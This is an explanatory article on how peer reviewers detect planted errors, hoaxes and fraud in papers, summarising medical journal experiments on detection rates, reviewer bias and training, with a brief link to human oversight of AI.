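# Planted errors, hoaxes and nonsense papers that slipped past expert reviewers

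## What do planted errors, hoaxes and fake papers test?

In peer review, a journal or conference asks outside experts, called referees or reviewers, to judge a piece of research before it decides whether to publish. More than 65,000 English-language journals use some form of peer review, and researchers spend about 68.5 million hours a year on it, according to *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review*, a survey of 322 journal editors in five disciplines. The label "peer-reviewed" also matters well outside universities. Richard Smith, who edited the medical journal BMJ for 13 years, recalls a newspaper editor whose only question before a medical story could go on the front page was whether the paper had been peer reviewed.

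Smith (2006) points out in *Peer review* that hardly anyone had studied peer review until recently. One direct way to study it is to give referees a bad paper and see what they do. Journal editors have done this with papers containing deliberate mistakes, and hoaxers have done it to embarrass a field or a publisher. A few fraudsters have also tested referees unintentionally, by getting invented results into good journals.

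This record is also useful to people who design ways of supervising AI systems. Many of their schemes depend on a person noticing what is wrong with a text that they didn't write and have little time to read. One example is iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of an AI, and the AI then learns to imitate the result. Referees have looked for flaws in other people's texts for decades, and in some experiments the tester knew exactly which mistakes the text contained, so we can measure how often a competent reader catches them.

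### From submission to decision

At some medical journals, most submissions never reach an outside referee. The *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, an American journal, followed the usual process. An editor-in-chief read the abstract of each new manuscript and rejected those that did not fit the journal's mission. A deputy editor who knew the subject then decided which of the rest to send to outside referees. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Kravitz, Franks and colleagues, 2010) reports that 2,264 (36%) of the 6,213 manuscripts received between 2004 and 2008 were sent out. At the BMJ in Smith's time, the editors rejected 60% of submissions without outside review.

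The American journal looked for three referees for each remaining manuscript. It found three for 61% of them and only two for 35%. Each referee writes comments and recommends that the editor accept the paper, ask for revisions or reject it. The editor reads the reports and decides.

Almost nobody pays referees to review papers. Verma (2026) writes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. They fit it around their own research. In a BMJ trial that *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers, referees spent a little under two hours on a manuscript on average, though the time varied widely. That is enough time to read a paper carefully, but far too little to redo the analysis.

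Reviewers' attention is becoming scarcer. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma. At least two-thirds of the committee had therefore not served on the previous one. The organisers also added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review, as King and Worthington (2026) note in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. Journals also face surging submissions and a shrinking pool of reviewers, according to Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026). *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes one journal that turned down a manuscript, saying it lacked the capacity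 to review it.

### What the referee has to go on

A referee gets the manuscript's text, tables and figures, and any supplementary files, but usually not the raw measurements, the computer code that turned them into results, or the laboratory records. In its *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tells editors to give reviewers all material that may be relevant, but acknowledges that journals differ in what data they ask for. In the survey of 322 editors, 12% of those who answered the question said their journal required authors to post data in a trusted repository, and 7% said the same of code.

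Of the 210 editors who gave a clear view, 200 would back a referee who asked for the raw data, though few would make acceptance depend on receiving it. But someone has to ask for the data and then check it. The BMJ reserved the right to demand raw data in Smith's day and used it "once or twice", but found the work difficult, expensive and slow.

The best evidence on how much difference access to each patient's data would make comes from the journal *Anaesthesia*, where one editor examined all 526 randomised trials (which assign patients to treatments by chance) submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, the editor obtained the spreadsheet with each patient's values. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports false data in 44% of the trials with a spreadsheet and in 2% of those without.

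Prior suspicion explains little of that gap, although the choice of countries may explain some. Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only from trials that already looked suspicious, but from early 2019 the journal routinely asked for them from the countries that sent it the most manuscripts. Subtracting the earlier cases from Carlisle's totals leaves 137 spreadsheets from the later period, of which 59 (43%) held false data. "False" here covers wrong calculations as well as invented data, and one person made the judgement. Even with a spreadsheet, false data could be missed at first. In one trial, Carlisle noticed repeated runs of numbers only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then said that a medical student had made the data up.

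Most authors share their data when a journal asks. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) examined 68 trials submitted to the same journal, 53 of which had no statement about whether the data were available. The journal requested data from all 68 and received them from 59, though only 24 clearly sent their code. Six trial teams found mistakes in their own manuscripts after the request arrived. So referees see little of the evidence behind a paper largely because of habit and lack of time, and any test of referees has to take this into account, because it is unfair to blame them for missing what they were not given.

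### Four ways to be wrong

The tests differ in what is wrong with the paper and in who knows about it.

In a planted-error experiment, the tester takes a real paper, often one already in print, and adds errors in chosen places. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* used five articles from the journal *Neurology* with ten deliberate errors in each, some of which broke the published guidelines for reporting that type of study. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a larger experiment in which a journal asked 607 referees to take part and sent them papers with nine major errors each. The average referee found 2.6. In this kind of work, a major error is one that the testers define as serious enough to undermine the study's conclusion. The referees may know that they are in a study, but they do not know where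 the errors are. Because the tester does know, the result is a score and not just a yes or no. The test is somewhat artificial, since the testers choose which mistakes to plant and how visible to make them.

A hoax paper is one that its author believes is wrong throughout and submits to see whether a journal will accept it, before revealing the hoax. The best-known hoax is the physicist Alan Sokal's parody of cultural theory, which the journal *Social Text* printed in 1996. A hoax is normally just accepted or rejected, and there is no list of errors to mark a referee against. People may also honestly disagree about whether the paper was worthless, but such disagreement is rare when a tester has swapped a correct statistic for a wrong one.

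Many hoaxes target predatory journals, which charge authors a fee, publish almost anything and often only pretend to run peer review. Larson and Shelomi (2025), in *Stinging predatory journals*, recommend that such a sting contain warning signs that would stop it at any reputable journal, and that its authors reveal it publicly afterwards. This is a good way to expose a publisher, but it shows little about expert reviewers because the paper may never have reached one.

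Nonsense papers have no coherent meaning. Many come from programs such as SCIgen, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in 2005. It strings computer-science phrases together according to grammatical rules. A specialist who reads a page of this should recognize it as nonsense, so an acceptance is more likely to mean that nobody read the paper than that a reviewer judged it badly. Some people submit generated text as a prank and confess, while others have used it to pad their publication lists and kept quiet.

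Real frauds also test peer review, though nobody means them to. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön and the social psychologist Diederik Stapel presented invented results as real measurements and hoped no one would find out. A competent fraud can write a paper with no visible flaw, because the argument is sound and the statistics follow from the made-up numbers. Smith concludes that peer review sometimes catches fraud by chance but is generally unreliable at it, because it works on trust. Fraud also has the worst records of any category, since an experimenter knows how many errors were planted, whereas the only known frauds are those that somebody eventually exposed.

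These categories sometimes overlap. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent hundreds of open-access publishers a dull, believable paper with grave scientific errors. He built it like a planted-error manuscript but used it as a hoax, and it produced the kind of result a hoax does.

### Counting what a referee catches

Suppose an editor plants ten errors in a manuscript and a referee sends back six criticisms. Three match planted errors, two point to real weaknesses in the original manuscript, and the sixth is wrong because the referee misread a table. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the referee reports, here three out of ten, or 30%. The sixth criticism is a false positive, a reported error that is not an error.

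The two good catches that were not on the editor's list show why false positives are harder to count than detections. The list covers only the planted errors, so someone has to judge every other objection on its merits. Otherwise, a referee who found real errors that weren't planted would look careless. But a detection rate alone can also mislead, because a referee who objected to every sentence in the manuscript would score 100% without giving a useful review.

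A detection rate also depends on what referees write down. It doesn't count flaws that a referee noticed but left out because they seemed too small to mention or because other flaws were already enough to reject the paper.

### Why acceptance and detection come apart

A journal's acceptance of a paper doesn't show that the referees missed its flaws, mainly because editors can overrule them. Referees advise, and the editor or editorial board makes the final decision, as Taylor & Francis' *An editor’s guide to the peer review process* explains. Biomedical editors interviewed for *Journal editors’ perspectives on the roles and tasks of peer reviewers* said bluntly that they could override or ignore a recommendation. At the physics publisher IOP Publishing, an adjudicator steps in when the referees' reports disagree and may overrule a referee, according to the publisher's *general review procedure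 on IOP journals*.

Kravitz and colleagues show how often editors at one journal went against their referees. When every referee advised rejection, the editors rejected the manuscript 88% of the time, so about 18 of 157 such papers got past the first decision. The editors also rejected a fifth of the 1,080 manuscripts that no referee wanted to reject. They may have had good reasons unrelated to errors, since a sound paper can be a bad fit for a journal.

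Referees can reach the right verdict without finding many of a paper's errors. IJRITCC's *peer review*, a computing journal's description of its process, allows a referee who sees major problems on a first reading to reject the paper without further work. IOP Publishing sends a manuscript back to its authors if it has too many errors for the referees to comment on fully. In an experiment with nine major planted errors, a referee with those habits might spot one that is fatal, write two paragraphs and recommend rejection. The detection rate would be only 11%, but the recommendation would still help keep the paper out of the journal.

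A rejection doesn't prove detection either. The psychologists Peters and Ceci took 12 published papers from prestigious institutions, gave them invented authors at invented institutions, and sent them back to the journals that had printed them. According to Smith, three journals noticed, and eight of the other nine papers were rejected on grounds of poor quality. Peters and Ceci attributed the rejections to bias against obscure institutions. Some of the second referees may have found real flaws that the first had missed, but the verdicts alone aren't enough to tell.

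Referees' recommendations are also noisy. Kravitz and colleagues found that agreement between referees on whether to reject the same manuscript was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A referee's general leniency or severity affected the recommendation at least as much as the manuscript did. If referees voted to reject mainly because of errors in the paper, we would expect the manuscript to matter more.

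The written reports would be better evidence than the verdicts, though even they are not always the referee's own words. In the survey of 322 editors, 19% of those who answered thought it acceptable to edit a report because they disagreed with its recommendation, some of them without asking the referee. Outsiders also seldom get to read the reports. Only four of the surveyed editors, about 1%, said their journals publish them along with the decision letters. So when a journal prints a hoax, outsiders usually can't tell whether the referees missed the problem, the editor accepted the paper against their advice, or no referee saw it.

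## How many planted errors do journal reviewers find?

A planted-error experiment removes this uncertainty because the researchers read the reviewers' reports themselves. Two medical journals, *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and the BMJ, have run such experiments on hundreds of their own reviewers. On average, the reviewers reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

### An invented migraine trial

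For their study *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote a paper about a clinical trial that never took place. In the paper, patients with acute migraine received either propranolol, a common heart drug, or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The paper concluded that propranolol relieved the headaches. The team put 10 major and 13 minor errors in the paper and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals*. Of these, 203 replied, and 199 recommended what the journal should do with it.

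| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

Across all 199 reviewers, that comes to about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones.

The reviewers who wanted to reject the paper reported more than twice as many major errors as those who wanted to accept it, but they still left out six in ten of the major errors. Finding many errors may have led reviewers to reject the paper, or deciding to reject it may have led them to list more of its faults.

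The paper's results did not support its conclusion, but 68% of the reviewers did not notice. They could have seen the problem without raw data by comparing the results with the conclusion. Only 82 reviewers recommended acceptance or revision, so at least 50 of those who missed this flaw must have correctly recommended rejection for other, less important reasons.

Some reviewers find many more planted errors than others, and editors have some idea who they are. Callaham and colleagues (1998) had editors rate each review from 1 to 5, and compared the average ratings of 124 reviewers with the number of flaws each had reported in an invented manuscript. The highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as the poorly rated ones. The correlation was 0.53, so ratings were an imperfect guide, but they were a better one than how often a reviewer recommended acceptance or how often the editor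 agreed with the reviewer.

### Eight errors in a paper the BMJ had accepted

In the first BMJ experiment, described in *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a manuscript that the journal had accepted but not yet printed. They sent it to 420 reviewers and got 221 reports back, which mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average. Smith wrote in a 1997 BMJ editorial that nobody had spotted more than five and that 16% had spotted none.

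Given the average, the maximum of five is little further evidence that reviewers did badly. If every reviewer had a one-in-four chance of spotting each error, only about one reviewer in 221 would find six or more. The 16% who found nothing are more informative, because the same assumption predicts only 10%. Some reviewers must have been less able or less careful than the rest.

Godlee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better work when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. They randomly divided the reviewers into five groups. Two groups received the manuscript without the authors' names, and two others knew who the authors were. One group in each pair had to sign its reports. The fifth group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know it was part of an experiment.

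None of this made a statistically significant difference to the number of errors reviewers found. Godlee and colleagues reported averages from 1.7 to 2.1. People may behave differently when they know researchers are watching, but the fifth group did not know about the study. The published average combines this group with the one that differed from it only in knowing about the study. That average is 1.9, in line with the others, so the low scores are unlikely to be a side effect of taking part in an experiment.

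Reviewers who weren't told the authors' names seemed less likely to recommend rejection. Their odds of doing so were about half those of the other reviewers, but the margin of error includes no difference. Both groups found about the same number of errors, so if the effect is real, something other than the error count must explain it.

Accounts of this experiment differ on how many reviewers were sent the paper. Smith later wrote that 300 had received it, according to a letter in Times Higher Education from one of those reviewers. Martyn, one of the three researchers, gave the number as 400 in *Some questions from Socrates*, an imaginary conversation between the philosopher and a journal editor. According to the original paper, the researchers approached 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. The difference does not change the result, but treating 300 as the number of completed reviews would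 overstate the sample by more than a third. The editor in Martyn's dialogue recalls that a few reviewers felt tricked and wrote angry letters.

### A trial of training

Hardly any reviewers receive training, so training them is an obvious response to these results. The BMJ's second experiment, with 607 referees, tested this idea. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published papers about randomised trials. The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so doctors in any specialty could judge them. The team removed the authors' names, changed the titles and locations, and added nine major and five minor errors to each paper.

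All the reviewers had three weeks to report on the first paper, which they knew was part of a study. One group then attended a full day of training on what BMJ editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received similar material by post, with exercises and a CD-ROM, and a control group received no training. They were sent the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

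Two researchers then counted the major errors each reviewer had caught, without knowing which group the reviewer was in. Their counts agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the low scores don't come from confusion about whether a vague comment counts as catching an error.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the reviewers as a whole found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

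On the second paper, reviewers who had trained at home found an average of 3.14 major errors and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the control group. A day of training therefore helped reviewers find about one more error out of nine. On the third paper, the averages were 3.37 for home training, 3.18 for the workshop and 2.71 for the control group, but the differences were no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for how well each reviewer had done at the start.

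Both of the trained reviewers' averages rose slightly between the second paper and the third, but the control group's rose more, so the gap shrank. Researchers usually describe this as a training effect that faded, but the control reviewers may have learned from practice, or the errors in the third paper may have been easier to see. Weaker reviewers may also have dropped out, as they had earlier in the trial. People who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

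Training had a clearer effect on reviewers' recommendations to the editor. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, against 76% of the controls. For the third, 91% of the self-taught group recommended it, against 74% of the controls. Rejection was the right answer each time, because the researchers had planted serious errors in all three papers. But the reviewers didn't receive a sound paper for comparison, so it's hard to know whether the training taught them to recognise bad research or just made them harsher.

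Schroter and colleagues did not think the gains justified the training. Editors also rated the reviews on a five-point quality scale, and the self-taught group scored 0.29 higher than the controls on the second paper. Before the trial, the team had set 0.4 as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor. About four in five reviewers in each trained group had expected their reviews to improve. The trained reviewers spent only slightly longer on each manuscript, about 117 minutes compared with 109 for the controls, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

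Longer training might do more. The 2004 paper cites earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, although people who choose such training may differ in other ways. Smith, a co-author of the trial, notes that most of its participants had been reviewing for years, and suggests that younger reviewers might be easier to teach. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on medical questions, later reviewed ten studies of training for journal and grant reviewers. It concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors, which is about what the BMJ found.

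### Which errors reviewers catch

An average of 30% could mean that every error has a 30% chance of being caught, or that reviewers nearly always catch some errors and nearly always miss others. The BMJ results fall between these two extremes.

In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. If doctors can influence which treatment a patient gets, they may put the healthier patients in one group, and that group will then do better whether or not the treatment works. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected the papers pointed out this error, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers for each paper. The other reviewers also found fewer errors overall.

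The migraine experiment showed the same pattern, and here the flaw is specific and serious enough to invalidate a trial. It is also about as easy to catch as a reviewer of clinical trials could expect, since the method of randomisation is one of the first things to check in any guide to appraising a trial. Even so, on each paper more than 60% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection missed it.

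Schroter and colleagues report that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors related to the study's context. Reviewers also rarely noticed problems in tables, according to *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015), which cites the BMJ results.

The reviewers varied as much as the errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers that also discusses this experiment, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On the first paper, they caught an average of 2.58 errors, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, the standard deviation would have been only about 1.4. Luck can't explain all of that spread, so some people were better at the task or worked harder. An editor who sends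 a paper to one reviewer may learn of four or five of the nine errors, or none.

### Errors that nobody planted

All these figures depend on which errors the researchers chose to plant. If those errors were unusually subtle, the experiments would make reviewers look worse than they are. One way to check is to see how well readers catch mistakes that authors made themselves.

Cole and colleagues used a published report on stem cell treatment for chronic heart failure, which compared 191 treated patients with 200 controls. The report had passed peer review, and after critics complained, the journal had its statistics reviewed again and let it stand. The team defined a discrepancy as two or more statements that cannot all be true. They knew of 37 in the report, and their readers found another two.

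Reviewers needed no medical knowledge to spot many of these errors. One table gave 18.1% as the share of a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up half a percent. Another showed a measure of oxygen use falling from 1546 to 1539 but gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7. Some patients were recorded as attending check-ups after they had died or dropped out of the study.

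The researchers approached 343 people at conferences and workplaces in seven countries, and 260 agreed to take part. They asked each person to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. This is a much narrower instruction than a referee gets, and it told readers where to look. The scoring was also generous, because a reader who gave several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for all the others of that type in the table.

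The readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. One person found 26. Even the most commonly noticed discrepancy, a difference between the two groups' heart function at the start of the study, was missed by 82% of the readers. Nobody noticed that the numbers implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure severity scale that has no negative values.

These readers were not comparable to the BMJ's reviewers, so the severalfold gap in detection rates may overstate how much harder natural errors are to find than planted ones. Half of the readers were medical students, and those who reported their time spent a median of 20 minutes, against nearly two hours for a BMJ review. The readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task are a fairer comparison. They found 11.5% of the discrepancies, still less than half the rate in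 the BMJ experiments. Many participants also strayed from their instructions. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both main tables, and others said they had been comparing the two groups or thinking about the conclusions.

The paper was also a hard test because its discrepancies had already got past the journal's referees, so any that referees easily catch had probably been removed before publication. Planted errors have not been through this screening.

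A study of retracted papers has a similar bias. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports that 26.2% of the original reviews mentioned some sign of the problem that led to the retraction, and only 8.1% recommended rejection. The reviewers were better at noticing problems with data, methods and results than with plagiarism or authorship. But the sample includes only published papers, so it leaves out any that a journal rejected for good after a reviewer spotted a fatal problem. The 26.2% figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of how often reviewers notice such problems.

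Neither check gives reason to think the planted errors were unusually hard to find. Reviewers found errors at about the same rate in the retraction study as in the planted-error experiments, and at a much lower rate in the heart failure paper.

### The rates side by side

The table shows the average share of errors that reviewers or readers found. For the retracted papers, it shows the share of reviews in which the reviewer noticed some sign of the problem.

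| Study | What there was to find | Who looked | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 planted major errors | 199 reviewers | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 planted errors | 221 reviewers | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 planted major errors in each of 3 papers | 418 to 522 reviewers per paper | 29%, 30% and 33% |
| Cole and colleagues | 39 natural discrepancies | 260 readers, half of them medical students | 4.7% |
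| Pesquisa FAPESP | The problem behind a later retraction | About 260 reviews | 26% |

The results of the three planted-error experiments agree well, considering that the experiments used different papers and defined errors differently. The experiments also share several features that limit how far their results generalize.

All three studies tested reviewers for medical journals, mostly on reports of clinical trials. These reviewers can work through standard lists of what can go wrong in a trial. A referee for a mathematics journal has no such list, but can in principle check every step of a proof on the page. We can't tell from the medical figures which job is easier.

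The reviewers in these experiments also chose to take part, or at least to reply. In the BMJ's first experiment, 53% of the reviewers sent in reports, and about half of those considered for the second agreed to join. Reviewers who left the second experiment early had found fewer errors than those who stayed, so the full list of a journal's reviewers may find fewer errors on average than the published results show.

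None of the planted-error experiments included a sound manuscript, so they measured how many errors reviewers miss but not how often reviewers object to something correct.

Each test paper contained at least eight errors, and the migraine paper had 23. Few real submissions are that bad. Reviewers might notice a single serious error more easily in an otherwise good paper, or they might miss it because the rest of the paper leads them to trust it. The retracted papers are the closest example here, and roughly three in four of their reviews missed the problem.

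## Why do reviewers report so few of the errors?

In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments on peer review and grant review, Boudreau (2026) suggests treating the migraine experiment's count as a lower bound on the errors reviewers detected, because the researchers counted only those that reviewers wrote down. A reviewer may not see an error, may see it and leave it out of the report, may stop looking after finding enough to reject the paper, or may read the passage and think nothing is wrong with it. The error goes uncounted in every case, but the risk of a bad paper getting through differs.

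### Stopping at a fatal flaw

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the reviewers in the BMJ's first experiment and described it in a letter to Times Higher Education in June 2015. Greenhalgh had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable and would probably remain so, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors. The editors never took up the offer. Greenhalgh is sure that many other reviewers would also have written just enough to "hole the paper below the waterline" before going back to their jobs.

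If all three flaws were among the eight the researchers had planted, Greenhalgh's score was 38%, well above the average. Finding three more would have doubled the score without changing the advice to the editor, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement. But when a reviewer stops early, the authors get an incomplete list of errors and may send the paper to another journal with the rest still in it.

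Schroter and colleagues concede that some reviewers in the BMJ's training trial may have stopped in the same way. Early stopping could in principle hide many errors that reviewers noticed but didn't report. If every reviewer who recommended rejecting the migraine paper had seen all ten major errors, the average detection rate for the whole group would have been 70% instead of 34%. That is implausible, but the published rates can't rule out that many of the reviewers who rejected the paper stopped early.

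The idea that reviewers stop once they have found enough to reject a paper can't explain the results of those who didn't recommend rejection, since they had no such reason to stop. A reviewer who asks for revisions has to tell the authors what to revise, yet in the migraine experiment those who asked for revisions reported fewer major errors than those who recommended rejection, and those who recommended acceptance reported the fewest. Schroter and colleagues found a similar pattern at the BMJ.

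This comparison is a little unfair, since missing the errors is part of why reviewers recommend acceptance. But editors should worry most about reviewers who miss errors and recommend acceptance.

### Seen but left out

Reviewers in the migraine experiment reported a smaller share of the minor errors than of the major ones, probably in part because they chose not to mention some minor errors they noticed. According to Boudreau, the planted problems included misspelled drug names, duplicated tables and outdated references, and a reviewer who thinks a trial is worthless has little reason to mention the spelling. A reviewer who noticed that the results did not support the conclusion seems less likely to have recommended acceptance without mentioning it.

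The heart failure study by Cole and colleagues is a better test because it removed most of the reasons for keeping quiet about errors. Its readers did not have to decide whether to publish the report or worry about giving the authors too long a list, yet most of them found nothing. They were not comparable to the BMJ's reviewers, so we can't use the study to estimate how much those reviewers held back. But it shows that readers can miss nearly all the errors in a paper even when their only task is to find them.

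### Disagreement about what is an error

The researchers decided what counted as an error, and reviewers may have disagreed. Greenhalgh complains that the BMJ treated reviewing as a technical job of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Bruce and colleagues, cites a study in which editors and reviewers disagreed about what matters most in a report of a randomised trial. In *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, Patel (2014) cites a survey in which 56% of reviewers said they lacked guidance on how to review, and describes confusion even about what a randomised trial is.

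One of the errors in the migraine paper shows how a reviewer could read about a flawed method without noticing the problem. The invented researchers chose each day's treatment by flipping a coin at midnight. The coin is fair, so a reviewer might accept this as proper randomisation. But every patient who arrives the next day gets the same treatment, and a doctor who finds out which one it is can choose whom to enrol.

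Reviewers might also report few errors because they lack specialist knowledge. Boudreau points out that the *Annals* sent a paper about migraine to more than 200 reviewers, many more than it would normally consider suited to the subject. However, the BMJ chose trials that doctors in any specialty could judge, and its reviewers did no better.

Disagreement also can't explain why reviewers miss errors that anyone would consider wrong. The BMJ's first test paper contained inconsistent statistical results, and most reviewers of the migraine paper didn't notice that its conclusion didn't match its results.

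### Reading a welcome result

Reviewers must therefore have overlooked many errors. In 2010, Emerson, Warme and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether a paper's findings affect how many errors reviewers notice. It involved 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary by EASE, an association of science editors.

The researchers invented a trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. All the patients supposedly received a dose before the operation, and half of them, chosen at random, received antibiotics for another 24 hours. In one version of the paper, one treatment worked better than the other, and in the second there was no clear difference. The versions were otherwise identical and contained the same five subtle errors.

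Science News' *Journal bias* reports that doctors were debating which approach to use at the time, so either answer would have been useful to them. The journals had warned their reviewers that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, but did not identify it when it came. Each reviewer received one version at random.

| | Positive result | No difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recommending publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
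| Average number of errors found, out of 5 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers found twice as many errors in the version where the treatment made no difference, and they gave its methods section a lower score although the wording was identical. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the two groups of reviewers should have been about equally competent. Most likely, reviewers see little reason to ask how a study got a positive result, but a disappointing result makes them wonder whether something went wrong.

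The experiment is also the best evidence that early stopping is not the main reason reviewers report so few errors. Almost everyone who read the positive version wanted to publish it, so hardly anyone could have stopped because they had already decided to reject it, yet these reviewers found only 8% of the errors.

But expectation explains only a small part of what reviewers miss. Those who read the less welcome version still overlooked 83% of the errors, and on average they found less than half an error more than those who read the positive version. The effect on recommendations varied by journal. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% the other, according to Science News. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

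Both groups may also have noticed the same errors, with the reviewers who disliked the result writing more of them down to justify a harsher verdict. The methods scores can't rule this out, because a good impression can raise them without affecting error detection. In a later experiment at an orthopaedic journal, 119 reviewers read a paper with five subtle errors, and some of them could see the names of its prestigious authors. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods more highly, but both groups found the same number of errors.

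An older experiment had a similar result to Emerson's. In 1977 Mahoney sent behavioural scientists one of five versions of a paper containing a deliberate contradiction. Boudreau reports that about 71% of reviewers noticed the contradiction when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, but only 31% did when the results supported it. However, only 67 people completed reviews, about 13 for each version, and reviewers of the same version often disagreed. Boudreau considers the study an important forerunner but not a reliable measure of the effect.

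Some of the BMJ's reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Schroter and colleagues say that some of these reviewers assumed the papers were good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with them and looked harder.

Reviewers who know about the bias may be able to resist it. According to Discover magazine, a later experiment at a 2015 conference found a smaller preference for significant results than most earlier studies had. The researchers suggested that people at that conference may have been unusually aware of the bias.

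### Time

Lack of time is another obvious reason for missing errors. BMJ reviewers spent about two hours on each test paper, which would allow only about eight minutes for each of its 14 planted errors, even if they ignored the rest of the paper and didn't have to write a report. Individual times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes.

There is little evidence that more time would help reviewers find more errors. All three groups in the training trial spent less time on their third review than on either of the first two, but they reported slightly more errors in it.

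A proper test would randomly assign some reviewers to spend longer on a paper. None of the 22 randomised trials in the 2016 meta-analysis did this, and three tested ways to make the process faster. These trials therefore don't show how many more errors a reviewer would find in a third or fourth hour. Longer reviews would also add to an already large workload. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course*, cite an estimate that peer review takes up more than 100 million hours of researchers' time a year.

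### Which remedies work

Journals have tried several ways to get better reviews, and the results help test the explanations above. If reviewers miss errors because they don't know what to look for, training and checklists should help. If they are careless because they are anonymous, they should do better when they have to sign their reviews.

The table gives the pooled results from Bruce and colleagues. An effect of 1 would mean that the remedy raised quality by one standard deviation.

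| Remedy | What the trials measured | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistical reviewer | Quality of the final manuscript | 0.58 (0.19 to 0.98) |
| Giving reviewers a checklist | Quality of the final manuscript | 0.19 (−0.22 to 0.61) |
| Revealing reviewers' names | Quality of the review | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Hiding authors' names | Quality of the review | 0.12 (−0.12 to 0.36) |

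Adding a statistician helped most. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.58 means the average manuscript in the group with a statistician was better than about 72% of those in the group without one. But this result comes from only two trials, with a total of 105 manuscripts, at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. In the first trial, according to Boudreau, the improvement was not statistically significant when the researchers compared the groups as originally assigned. It became significant only after they reclassified four manuscripts that had received a statistical review by mistake. Manuscripts in the treatment group also got an extra reviewer, so some of the benefit may have come from having another reader rather than from statistical expertise.

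Revealing reviewers' names improved their reviews slightly, enough to move a review from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. It also cut the odds of a reviewer recommending rejection by 44%, which outweighs the small gain in quality if the paper has serious errors. Hiding the authors' names had no clear effect on the quality of reviews or the rejection rate.

None of these outcomes measures how many errors reviewers found. Editors judge a review partly on whether its comments are constructive, and the manuscript scale measures how fully authors describe their research, not how good the research is. In the BMJ's first experiment, which did count errors, neither signing reports nor hiding authors' names made a difference.

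Training reviewers has also had disappointing results. Bruce and colleagues combined five comparisons with 616 reviewers, covering workshops, self-study, mentoring by senior reviewers and feedback from editors. They found no improvement in review quality, though the results varied from trial to trial. The slight gain in error detection reported in Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* comes from the BMJ's own trial, the only one in the review that counted errors, so it isn't independent support for the BMJ's result.

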